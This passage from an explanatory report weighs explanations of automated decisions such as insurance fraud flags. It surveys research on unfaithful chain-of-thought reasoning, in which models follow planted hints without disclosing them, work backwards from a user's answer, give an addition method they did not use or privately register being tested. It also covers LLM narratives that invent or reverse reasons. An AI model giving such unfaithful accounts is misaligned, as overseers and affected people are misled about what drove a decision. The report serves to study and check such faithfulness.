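These are worst cases, and an insurer's model may not be one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used the shares to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Predictions from SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Those from LIME, to which the theorem does not apply, were much better on some tasks and no better on others.

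The theorem does not imply that SHAP values are miscalculated, and there are still several ways to answer "what if?". If the model is linear, SHAP describes its behaviour exactly. For very small changes, the model's rate of change at the case gives the right answer. For a larger change to one claim, the insurer can run the model once more with the input changed to 18 hours and read the score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs for a small effect with over 90 percent sensitivity, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

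Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative results to anchors and counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be, given its output for the case. SHAP and anchors are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are not informative about smooth functions in general. All three become informative if the model is known to be simple enough, for example a shallow tree or a function whose output can't change too fast. The developer could also certify that an explanation holds for a whole region around the case.

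Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, current local explanations are meaningless. That seems too strong for someone concerned with a single claim. The statement that a bill for 15 hours would have scored 0.78 is true and useful to the provider, however complex the model is. But it doesn't show how the model treats a bill for 14 hours, or any other provider's claim, which a supervisor checking the whole model would want to know.

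How much a supervisor can learn from explanations depends on the type of model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers a linear model that sorts cases into two classes. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to a case that would reverse the decision. In this model, that change alters every input the model uses, in proportion to its weight, so one counterfactual is enough to tell whether the model uses the postcode. Anchors, which give conditions under which the decision mostly stays the same, in the worst case add nothing to what the supervisor could learn from the decisions alone. These results assume that the explanations are truthful, but *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns that a model's owner can choose or shape explanations to look harmless.

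### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that the insurer happened to train. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the algorithm processes the cases, so another run may produce a different model that is just as accurate. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) uses Black, Raghavan and Barocas's definition of this phenomenon, model multiplicity, in which equally accurate models for the same task differ internally. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where such models give conflicting predictions, from explanation multiplicity, where several explanations of the same case are equally plausible.

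Suppose the home-care model also uses the number of visits billed, which tends to rise with the hours. One training run produces a model that relies mainly on the hours, and another produces one that relies mainly on the visits. Both models detect fraud equally well and flag the claim. The explanation given to the provider is "unusual hours" in one case and "unusual number of visits" in the other, so the provider would need different documents to reply.

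In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when two inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of inputs by importance can have all three of these properties: it is faithful to the model, it stays the same after retraining, and it puts every pair of inputs in order. Two equally good models can rank the correlated inputs in opposite orders, so a ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie.

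Their example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 training runs, income may rank first about half the time and the debt ratio the other half, so the main reason in a refusal letter depends on chance. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable importance rankings in 68 percent. They measured importance averaged over many cases, so the 68 percent isn't the proportion of applicants whose own reasons would change.

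One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP values and report a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. An honest reason code would then be "income and debt ratio, which the data cannot separate." But if a single model made the decision, the average may not describe what that model computed. To avoid this, the lender would also have to average the models' scores and base the decision on the result. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) takes this approach and finds that combined models give more consistent explanations, but it does not present the problem as solved.

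Advice to the affected person can also become outdated when the model changes. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that counterfactuals computed for one model often fail for other models of similar accuracy. The provider who learns that 15 hours would have passed may find that a 15-hour bill is flagged after the insurer's next update.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

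In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models when decisions have serious consequences. The explanations these models give are faithful because the model itself is the explanation. Rudin bases the argument partly on the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations and partly on the claim that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models on structured data with meaningful inputs.

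Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must misrepresent the model in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent, and because users don't know which cases those are, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

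This objection applies to a simplified copy of the whole model, which is what Rudin means by an explanation, but not to every statement about a single case. A counterfactual, for example, is much smaller than the model and can be entirely accurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly replies to Rudin that local explanations can be useful within stated limits if people test them systematically. That reply depends on the testing, though, and a reason code on an examiner's screen usually comes without any test result.

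*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) questions whether an explanation has to copy the model's computation. People rely on human experts whose stated reasons often don't match the process behind their judgement, as Clancey found with MYCIN's doctors. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false. The paper cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. But others can check an expert's reason against the world, whereas a SHAP value is only a claim about the model and is no use to a reviewer if that claim is wrong.

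Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret program that predicts reoffending for American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. SHAP avoids part of this problem because it runs the actual model. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite work showing that one version of SHAP, which averages over cases with the same known facts, can attribute a large share of the output to an input the model ignores.

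Another premise is that explanations leave out too much. Rudin gives the example of a method that highlights the parts of a picture an image classifier relied on. The highlighted areas were nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so they showed which parts of the picture the network used but not how it used them. "New provider: +0.27" leaves a similar gap. Hatherley and colleagues accept that a post-hoc explanation cannot justify an output by itself, and propose combining it with information about how the developers built the system, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. For the home-care claim, this could support the decision to look at claims with high scores, but it would not fill the gap left by "New provider: +0.27".

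Rudin also objects that reviewers can't combine a black-box score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must somehow add that themselves. A home-care examiner who finds a contract for live-in care has the same difficulty, since nobody can say how far the contract should lower the 0.87. This matters much less if the score was only used to flag the case than if it counts as evidence for the refusal.

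Rudin argues that explaining a black box leaves people with two models to check instead of one, and that complicated models make mistakes in the data more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers for each defendant. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. An explanation that correctly identifies the answer that raised a score could help a reviewer find an error that mattered, but an unfaithful explanation would lead the reviewer to check the wrong answer.

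## Can a language model write the missing rationale?

"New provider: +0.27" still lacks the written rationale that an expert could have attached to a rule. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, can write one in seconds, but it can justify the opposite decision just as easily. If an examiner asks why the insurer refused the home-care claim, the model may write that one carer can hardly work 19 hours in a day. If the examiner asks why the insurer paid, it may write that carers sometimes stay on when a colleague fails to arrive. Both explanations read well, so the examiner needs to know how the explanation is connected to the decision.

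Whether a language model can write the missing rationale depends on what it is used for. If it reads the claim and recommends a decision, its explanation should name whatever influenced the recommendation. If it puts another model's SHAP values into prose, anyone who has the values can check the prose against them. If it drafts a rationale for a rule, an expert has to confirm that the draft is true of home care.

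### When a model explains its own answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An insurer that gave such a model the home-care file would receive a few paragraphs of reasoning and then a recommendation. This reasoning resembles MYCIN's trace, but MYCIN printed the rules it ran, while a language model generates text that may leave out some of what influenced its answer.

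*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023. They added a bias to the prompt, for instance by attributing one of the possible answers to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a similar design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young summarizes. They gave two models multiple-choice exam questions with one of six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or a supposed answer key, that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would include it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, included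 it in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a thorough-looking argument was not evidence that the reasoning was complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. Each of 498 questions came once without a hint and six times with one, always pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7 percent of cases. Young also searched for telltale words, such as "professor", in the reasoning and in the final answer that a user would see. Five of the 12 models show the range:

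| Model | Reasoning openly relied on the hint | Telltale words in the reasoning | Telltale words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The final answers often left out information that was in the reasoning. The model was not necessarily concealing it, since a short answer to an exam question has little room for reasons. But an insurer that keeps only the final text of a recommendation may lose the part that mentions what actually influenced it.

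DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent here and 39 percent in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since then and that the judge applied a broader standard. The rates therefore depend heavily on the test. For hints about a professor's opinion, a method that mainly searched for telltale words rated 97.3 percent of the reasoning as faithful, while the judge accepted only 53.9 percent. Reasoning can mention the professor and then present an argument as if the opinion had played no part. An examiner who sees the professor mentioned could easily mistake such reasoning for a faithful account.

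Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint. The judge found open reliance on the hint in 79.4 percent of cases when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5 percent when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Claim files are full of earlier decisions and colleagues' opinions, which resemble the hints that the reasoning disclosed least often. The insurer can test for this by submitting the home-care file with and without a note that the regional manager suspects this provider. If the recommendation changes and the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the examiner knows that the stated grounds are incomplete.

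Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly. An examiner could ask a model whether claim A is more suspicious than claim B, and then whether B is more suspicious than A. If the model said yes both times, at least one of its arguments would have to be wrong, even if both were fluent.

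Incomplete reasoning can still be informative, as Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argue in a post cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). Young separates the strict requirement that reasoning mirror the computation from the weaker one that it correlate with behaviour people want to detect. Suppose the manager's note influenced 100 recommendations and the reasoning for 70 of them included this influence. A supervisor who read ten at random would almost certainly discover the practice. But a provider whose case was among the other 30 would get an explanation that left out the reason for the refusal.

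### Checking a stated reason against the model's internals

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether it did what its explanation describes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024.

1. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model. It approximately reproduces the original's internal activity with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
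2. For a single prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and removed those that hardly affected the output.
3. They grouped the remaining features by meaning, using examples of text that activated them.
4. They suppressed one group at a time in the original model and checked whether the output changed as expected.

The model correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. When asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Internally, one path had computed an approximate sum, near 92, and another had computed that the last digit must be 5. The model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, so its explanation didn't have to match its method.

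Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute directly. The prompt included the user's own answer to the whole problem, which was 4. Since the next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (A calculator gives about 0.76.)

Sometimes the stated reason did match. The model was given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. It proposed asking about visual disturbances and gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. The researchers found features for pre-eclampsia inside the model. When they suppressed those features, the model instead proposed asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a different diagnosis.

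Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small part of the computation. An experienced person needs an hour or two to understand one prompt, plus time for the suppression tests. An examiner with forty claims doesn't have that much time, and an insurer that rents the model from a vendor usually can't see its internals at all. The researchers also warn that their method would quite likely miss a problem, so finding nothing suspicious is little reassurance.

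*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that gives its results in words. One copy of a model learns to describe a piece of internal activity, and a second copy learns to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions uncovered cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but never wrote this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, a description can't be checked directly because nobody knows in advance what the activity encodes. The researchers therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, and an examiner would need to do the same.

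Anthropic's interpretability team no longer aims mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An insurer that moves to a stronger model may get better recommendations but less revealing explanations.

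### A good argument from an unknown process

The model's explanation of 36 plus 59 didn't describe how it got the answer, but the arithmetic was sound. Anyone who adds the ones and carries the 1 will also get 95, which justifies the answer even if they don't know how the model reached it. The same kind of check shows that the cosine of 0.8 is wrong. How the model found the steps matters much less if a reader can verify each one.

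Suppose the language model recommends refusing the home-care claim because the rota places the carer at two addresses 45 km apart at 2 p.m., and the contract covers only visits that took place. The examiner can check the rota and the contract. If both are as described, the examiner can refuse payment for the impossible visit on those grounds and defend the refusal to the provider without mentioning the model. If the model instead argued that "the billing pattern is atypical of a small provider", the examiner would have nothing comparable to check.

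Checking the stated grounds doesn't reveal what the text left out. For example, even if every sentence in the recommendation is true, the examiner still has to check whether the contract allows pooled billing.

Good arguments in individual cases also don't show that the model treats providers alike. It might scrutinize claims more closely when the owner has a foreign name and find a real irregularity each time, while missing similar ones at other companies. Every refusal would then have valid grounds, but the practice would still be discriminatory. To detect it, a supervisor would have to test the process as well as check the arguments, by changing the names on a sample of files and running the model on them again.

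Some researchers use the model's written steps to compute the answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into program code, and a computer runs the code to get the answer. The code is then a faithful account of how the computer reached the answer, although the model may have mistranslated the question. The method is better suited to applying a contract clause about maximum hours than to judging whether a signature looks forged.

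### Putting SHAP values into prose

If a language model only describes another model's SHAP values, its description can be checked against a table of those values. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) ran this check in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, using predictions about credit, employment and education. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each of four datasets. They gave five language models each person's details and three largest SHAP values, along with typical details of people who had succeeded, and asked for a short explanation. Another language model extracted the factual statements from each explanation for comparison with the table. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand, and 94 were completely correct.

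| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction of influence | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86 percent of the errors about direction, the text attributed the bad result to a fact that had helped the person. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In data on Saudi employees, for example, having one to five years of experience always lowered the predicted risk that someone would leave. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. The two small models presented more than half of all favourable facts as unfavourable, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with 3 percent.

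Language models also made up reasons when the table contained none. For a third of the students predicted to fail, the three largest SHAP values all pointed towards passing. Two of the language models presented some of these factors as risks, and wrote to students with no failed classes that they had faced challenges in the past. GPT-4o mini wrote to employees with outside job offers that they had few offers, and suggested that this showed a lack of confidence.

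The errors tend to occur where the predictive model departs from common sense, so the language model obscures the surprising behavior that might reveal a fault.

For the home-care claim, a generated explanation might read: "We flagged this claim because one carer billed for 19 hours in a single day. The provider registered only recently, and its billing has grown unusually fast since then. The clients also live too far apart for the carer to have made all the visits." The first sentence is accurate. But the scoring model uses only the hours, the provider's newness and the distance between clients, so billing growth can't have affected the score. The language model would have added it because sham companies often grow quickly. The last sentence turns distance's share of +0.07 into a finding about travel times, which the scoring model doesn't use. An examiner who knows about sham companies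 would probably find the whole text convincing, and the provider might spend a week collecting records to explain its growth.

In the experiment, a program found the errors by comparing each text with the SHAP table. The counts therefore don't measure how many errors a human reader would notice, and a reader who receives only the text can't check it against the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite research in which lay people preferred such narratives to the raw SHAP values, but people can prefer a narrative without noticing its errors.

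The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini described the direction of the most important factor correctly for only 37 percent of women, against 70 percent of men, because women more often had one to five years of experience, which triggered the error. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not remove this error. But when the researchers disclosed that a student's health was very bad, GPT-4o mini sometimes attributed the prediction to it, even though they had told it in the prompt that the predictive model had not used health.

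An insurer can catch many of these mistakes automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts each factor's value, direction and rank from the text and reports any mismatch with the SHAP table. Another component looks up the correct entry and sends instructions for revising the text. To catch the invented growth in billing, the check would also have to reject any factor that isn't among the scoring model's inputs. But *How good is my story?* (2024) points out that agreement with the SHAP values shows the text is faithful to the predictive model only if the SHAP values are themselves faithful.

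### Drafting rationales for rules

A rationale for a rule has to give a true and relevant reason for it. It doesn't have to describe a hidden computation, because the rule's conditions are already visible. A language model can help because it was trained on a wide range of text. If an insurer has 300 rules without rationales, a model could draft a reason and a list of possible exceptions for each in an afternoon. The home-care experts could then correct the drafts instead of writing them from scratch.

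The draft is least reliable about the rule's history. A language model that has seen no record of who chose the 16-hour limit might write that the limit "reflects established guidance on carer fatigue". An expert who knows that tired carers make mistakes might approve the sentence without asking which guidance that is. The insurer should leave the source blank unless someone can produce a document or remembers the decision.

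The insurer can test whether a draft supports the number in a rule by asking the model for separate rationales for limits of 12, 16 and 20 hours, without revealing which limit is in force. If all three are equally convincing, none of them is a good reason to prefer 16.

The request also affects what the expert can judge. If asked to justify Robodebt's averaging, a language model might write that averaging smooths out fluctuations and gives a balanced picture of a person's income. That is true of a year's income but irrelevant to a fortnight's entitlement. If asked when averaging gives the wrong amount, the model would be more likely to write "when income varies from one fortnight to the next", which officials could have checked against their records. For the home-care rule, the expert could write down the exceptions they know before reading the model's list, so that the list adds to their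 judgement instead of replacing it.

An expert's approval shows that the draft agrees with what experts believe, but experts can share a mistake. For example, generations of medical teachers would have approved the explanation "bacteria eat glucose". Someone should therefore test the approved text against past cases where the records allow.

The same approach could help with the combination of long hours and a new provider that SHAP identified. A language model could list possible reasons for the pattern and the documents that would distinguish between them. An investigator could then check those documents for a sample of the claims before anyone writes a rationale.

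## Can a model be built so that its decisions come with reasons?

The insurer would have less to explain afterwards if it restricted its model to a form that people can read, or trained it to name what looks suspicious about a case before computing a score. The explanation then comes from the same calculation as the score, which is why Rudin prefers such models for serious decisions. But the restriction may make the model less accurate, and what it displays may still not be a reason that an examiner could give the home-care provider.

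### Models that a person can read

A point scorecard awards whole-number points for each fact and adds them up. A learning algorithm chooses the points from past cases. For home-care claims, it might produce this:

| Fact about the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| The bill is for more than 16 hours | 4 |
| The provider registered less than a year ago | 2 |
| The clients live more than 30 km apart | 1 |

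The home-care claim gets 7 points. If the insurer flags claims with 6 points or more, an examiner can see that the same bill from an established provider would get 5 and pass. But this scorecard adds 2 points for a new provider whether the day is long or short, so it can't represent the combination of long hours and a new provider that the black-box model relied on.

A learned rule list can represent it:

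if the bill is for more than 16 hours ∧ the provider registered less than a year ago then the probability of fraud is 70%

else if the bill is for more than 16 hours then it is 20%

else it is 2%

The software stops at the first rule whose conditions hold. The second rule therefore covers only established providers, although it doesn't mention registration. In a list of 125 rules, someone reading rule 90 has to remember that none of the first 89 applied. Other models, such as RuleFit, check all their rules and add up the weights of those whose conditions hold. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) points out that a weighted combination of many rules can be less transparent than a list, even if each rule is readable.

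An additive model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that also includes tables for selected pairs of inputs. If p is the probability of fraud, it computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for input j and fⱼₖ is the table for inputs j and k. Suppose the insurer trained an EBM that also gave the home-care claim 0.87:

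| Part of the model | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.2 |
| 19 hours | +1.6 |
| New provider | +0.8 |
| Clients 45 km apart | +0.2 |
| 19 hours and a new provider together | +1.5 |
| Total | 1.9, which corresponds to p = 0.87 |

These figures resemble SHAP values, but they are the model's whole calculation, and the combination's contribution is listed separately. A reviewer can also use the curves to see how a different input would change the result. For example, if 12 hours contributes 0.1 and the combination contributes nothing, the total falls to −1.1 and the probability to 0.25.

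An EBM can be large. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, counted an average of 2,278 table entries in EBMs trained on 24 real-world datasets. LightGBM, a black-box method that adds up many decision trees, had 3,051 end points in its trees. A supervisor checking every entry would have almost as much to read in the EBM as in LightGBM. For a single claim, though, the examiner needs only one entry from each curve or table.

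In a concept model, a neural network first estimates how strongly a case shows certain human-named features, called concepts, and then computes the decision from those estimates. For the home-care claim, it might output "implausible working day: 0.94" and "unproven provider: 0.90", followed by a fraud score of 0.87. The step from the raw data to the concepts remains a black box, but the output is in terms that the examiner's colleagues use.

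### Teaching a network the experts' concepts

This approach needs training cases labelled with concepts, which few organisations have. Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, took the labels from experts' rules. *Human-Interpretable Explanations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Balayan 2022), by one of these researchers, explains that fraud analysts know what suspicious evidence looks like but have no training in machine learning, so the lists of features from LIME and SHAP don't suit them.

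In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) describe JOEL, a system they built for an online retailer.

1. Fraud analysts helped to draw up a list of concepts, such as "Suspicious Payment" and "Good customer history".
2. The researchers linked the retailer's existing rules to these concepts, and specialists supervised the roughly 300 links. For example, they linked a rule about customers who had tried several cards in a week to both "Suspicious Customer" and "Suspicious Payment".
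3. A program labeled 9.3 million past payments with the concepts of whichever rules had fired.
4. A neural network learned to predict the concepts from the payment data and fraud from the concepts.
5. Three analysts reviewed 1,561 payments and marked the concepts they saw. The researchers used 1,000 of these to correct the network and the rest to test it.

The table gives the AUC for four of the 12 concepts. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the concept above a random case without it, and guessing gives 0.5.

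| Concept | Tested on labels from rules | Tested on analysts' labels | Analysts' labels, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious Items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious Payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious Customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The network had learned to reproduce the rules, but on the analysts' labels it did worse than guessing for six concepts before the correction and for four afterwards. The labels may be part of the problem. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently, and in a preliminary test the analysts' accuracy was only 60 to 64 percent. Few of the rules described legitimate behaviour, so the network also had little from which to learn concepts such as "All details match".

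Making the decision depend on the concepts did not seem to harm fraud detection. The researchers also trained networks that predicted fraud and concepts side by side, and only one of these was among the 15 best at detecting fraud. But they concede that a network that computes its decision from a concept may not use the concept's meaning. For example, the output called "Suspicious Delivery" could in principle carry information about the price.

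Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, studied how best to combine many labels from rules with a few from people. They trained networks to minimize

L = α L_D + (1 − α) L_E

where L_D measures errors about fraud, L_E measures errors about concepts and α sets how much each matters. Networks that saw only 842 payments labeled by people caught about 15 percent of frauds at best, when the researchers allowed false alarms on 5 percent of honest payments. Training on about 4.8 million payments with labels from rules raised this to over 50 percent but made the concepts less accurate. The best compromise came from training on the rules' labels and then adjusting the network with the human labels alone. Compared with the networks that had seen only human labels, it caught more than five times as many frauds and was about 9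 percent better on concepts.

*DiConStruct* (2024), a later system from the same line of work, relied less directly on rules. Fraud analysts labeled 2,643 payments, and the researchers used 1,934 of these to train small models that labeled the rest of the data.

An insurer could map its 300 rules to perhaps 20 concepts and write a rationale for each concept. "Implausible working day" would then come with the text about sleep, travel and pooled billing. But the network doesn't apply the 16-hour rule, so it might output "implausible working day: 0.90" for a 13-hour bill, which the text would not fit. The examiner would have to check that the concept applies to the claim before using its rationale.

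### Turning learned rules into sentences

ExMo, a method from the security company OneSpan, learns a rule list and prints the rule that fired as a sentence. Mainali, Psychoula and Petitcolas (2022), in *ExMo*, borrowed a technique from text search to find good conditions. The program sorts numbers into ranges and writes all the fraudulent cases into one document and all the honest ones into another. It then multiplies the frequency of each combination of values by

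1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + d))

where N is the number of documents, here 2, and d is the number that contain the combination. The factor is 1 for a combination found in both documents and about 1.4 for one found in only one, so the program favours conditions that distinguish the two groups. A second program tries out thousands of lists made from these candidates and picks the most probable one.

For a patient in a diabetes dataset, ExMo printed that the probability of diabetes was 0.76 because her blood glucose, 152, was between 127.5 and 166.5 and her body mass index, 34.2, was above 29.65. Producing this explanation takes hardly any extra time.

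Because the list is readable, a doctor can also find its mistakes. None of its glucose ranges goes above 166.5, so a 40-year-old with a glucose level of 180 reaches the end of the list without matching a rule and gets a probability of 54.1 percent. A 40-year-old with a level of 110 gets 60.9 percent. Mainali and colleagues describe levels above 153 as diabetic, so the list gives the higher probability to the wrong patient. The sentence template also has no condition to print for the patient with 180.

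The lists for fraud were harder to read. The most accurate version had 125 rules with up to nine conditions each, on inputs with names such as "C14". An examiner could repeat one of these rules to a customer, but it might mean nothing to either of them.

### Using rules and a score together

An organisation can also keep a black-box model but have rules raise most of the alerts. *The accuracy versus interpretability trade-off in fraud detection model* (Nesvijevskaia, Ouillade and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for cheque deposits at a French bank. Only three people knew the bank's existing rules exactly, so that fraudsters would not learn them. The anti-fraud department could investigate at most 30 alerts a day, and its staff had to justify suspending accounts and reporting customers to the authorities.

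The researchers described 343,609 deposits using 300 patterns, then cut the patterns to 130 by consulting the bank's experts and removing duplicates. An algorithm searched nine months of data for short combinations of patterns that indicated costly fraud. The resulting rules raised the alerts, and the black-box score determined which alerts staff reviewed first. If staff had time left, the system added deposits that had a very high score but that no rule had caught.

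Those extra alerts took longer to investigate because they came without an explanation in business terms, but they could also reveal new kinds of fraud. When there were too many of them, the bank was to learn new rules from recent data to describe the new patterns that the score had detected.

On three months of later data, the model caught 77.8 percent of frauds, but only 5.6 percent of its alerts, or about 1 in 18, were correct. That was still much better than picking deposits at random, because only 0.1 percent of deposits were fraudulent. A readable rule gives the investigator a starting point, but with so many false alerts it can't justify an accusation. The rules found most of the frauds that the score alone would have found, and using both found more, with a few extra alerts a day. Three of the four researchers worked for the consulting firm that supplied the rule-learning method.

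### What readable models cost in accuracy

The studies by Krishnamoorthy and by Mainali and colleagues allow direct comparisons. XGBoost is another black-box method that adds up the outputs of decision trees. Here the AUC measures how well a model distinguishes the two outcomes it predicts, such as fraud and no fraud.

| Data | Readable models | Black-box models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 real-world datasets | EBM 0.908, RuleFit 0.900 | LightGBM 0.909, XGBoost 0.908 |
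| Diabetes | ExMo 0.81 | XGBoost 0.79 |
| Credit-card default | ExMo 0.76 | XGBoost 0.77 |
| Online payment fraud | ExMo 0.89, older rule-list method 0.69 | XGBoost 0.93, neural network 0.92 |

On most of these data, the insurer would lose little accuracy by choosing a readable model. The exception is payment fraud, where the black box rates an honest payment as more suspicious than a fraudulent one 7 percent of the time, and ExMo does so 11 percent of the time. Limiting ExMo's rules to five conditions makes them easier to read but raises its figure to 18 percent (an AUC of 0.82).

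Other studies also find small differences. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study in which black boxes had a limited advantage on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks and another that found no trade-off in public policy. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many datasets.

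*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, is less favourable to EBM. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating from chess in which a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. With the best settings, EBM reached 1,292 points and LightGBM 1,532, so LightGBM should win about 80 percent of their comparisons. The margins were smaller than this win rate suggests. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 14.4 percent lower than EBM's and 8.3 percent lower than LightGBM's. Krishnamoorthy's averages may look so close because a method can lose often but only by a little.

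Black boxes have also improved since. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on many tables and then apply to a new one. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that one such model, EXAONE-Tabular, leads CatBoost, a tree-based method that was near the top in 2025, by 365 Elo points. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on the same 51 datasets and puts another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, first. A claim that readable models match black boxes therefore needs a date and the name of the black box. But these datasets have at most 100,000 training cases, so an insurer with several hundred thousand claims may get different results.

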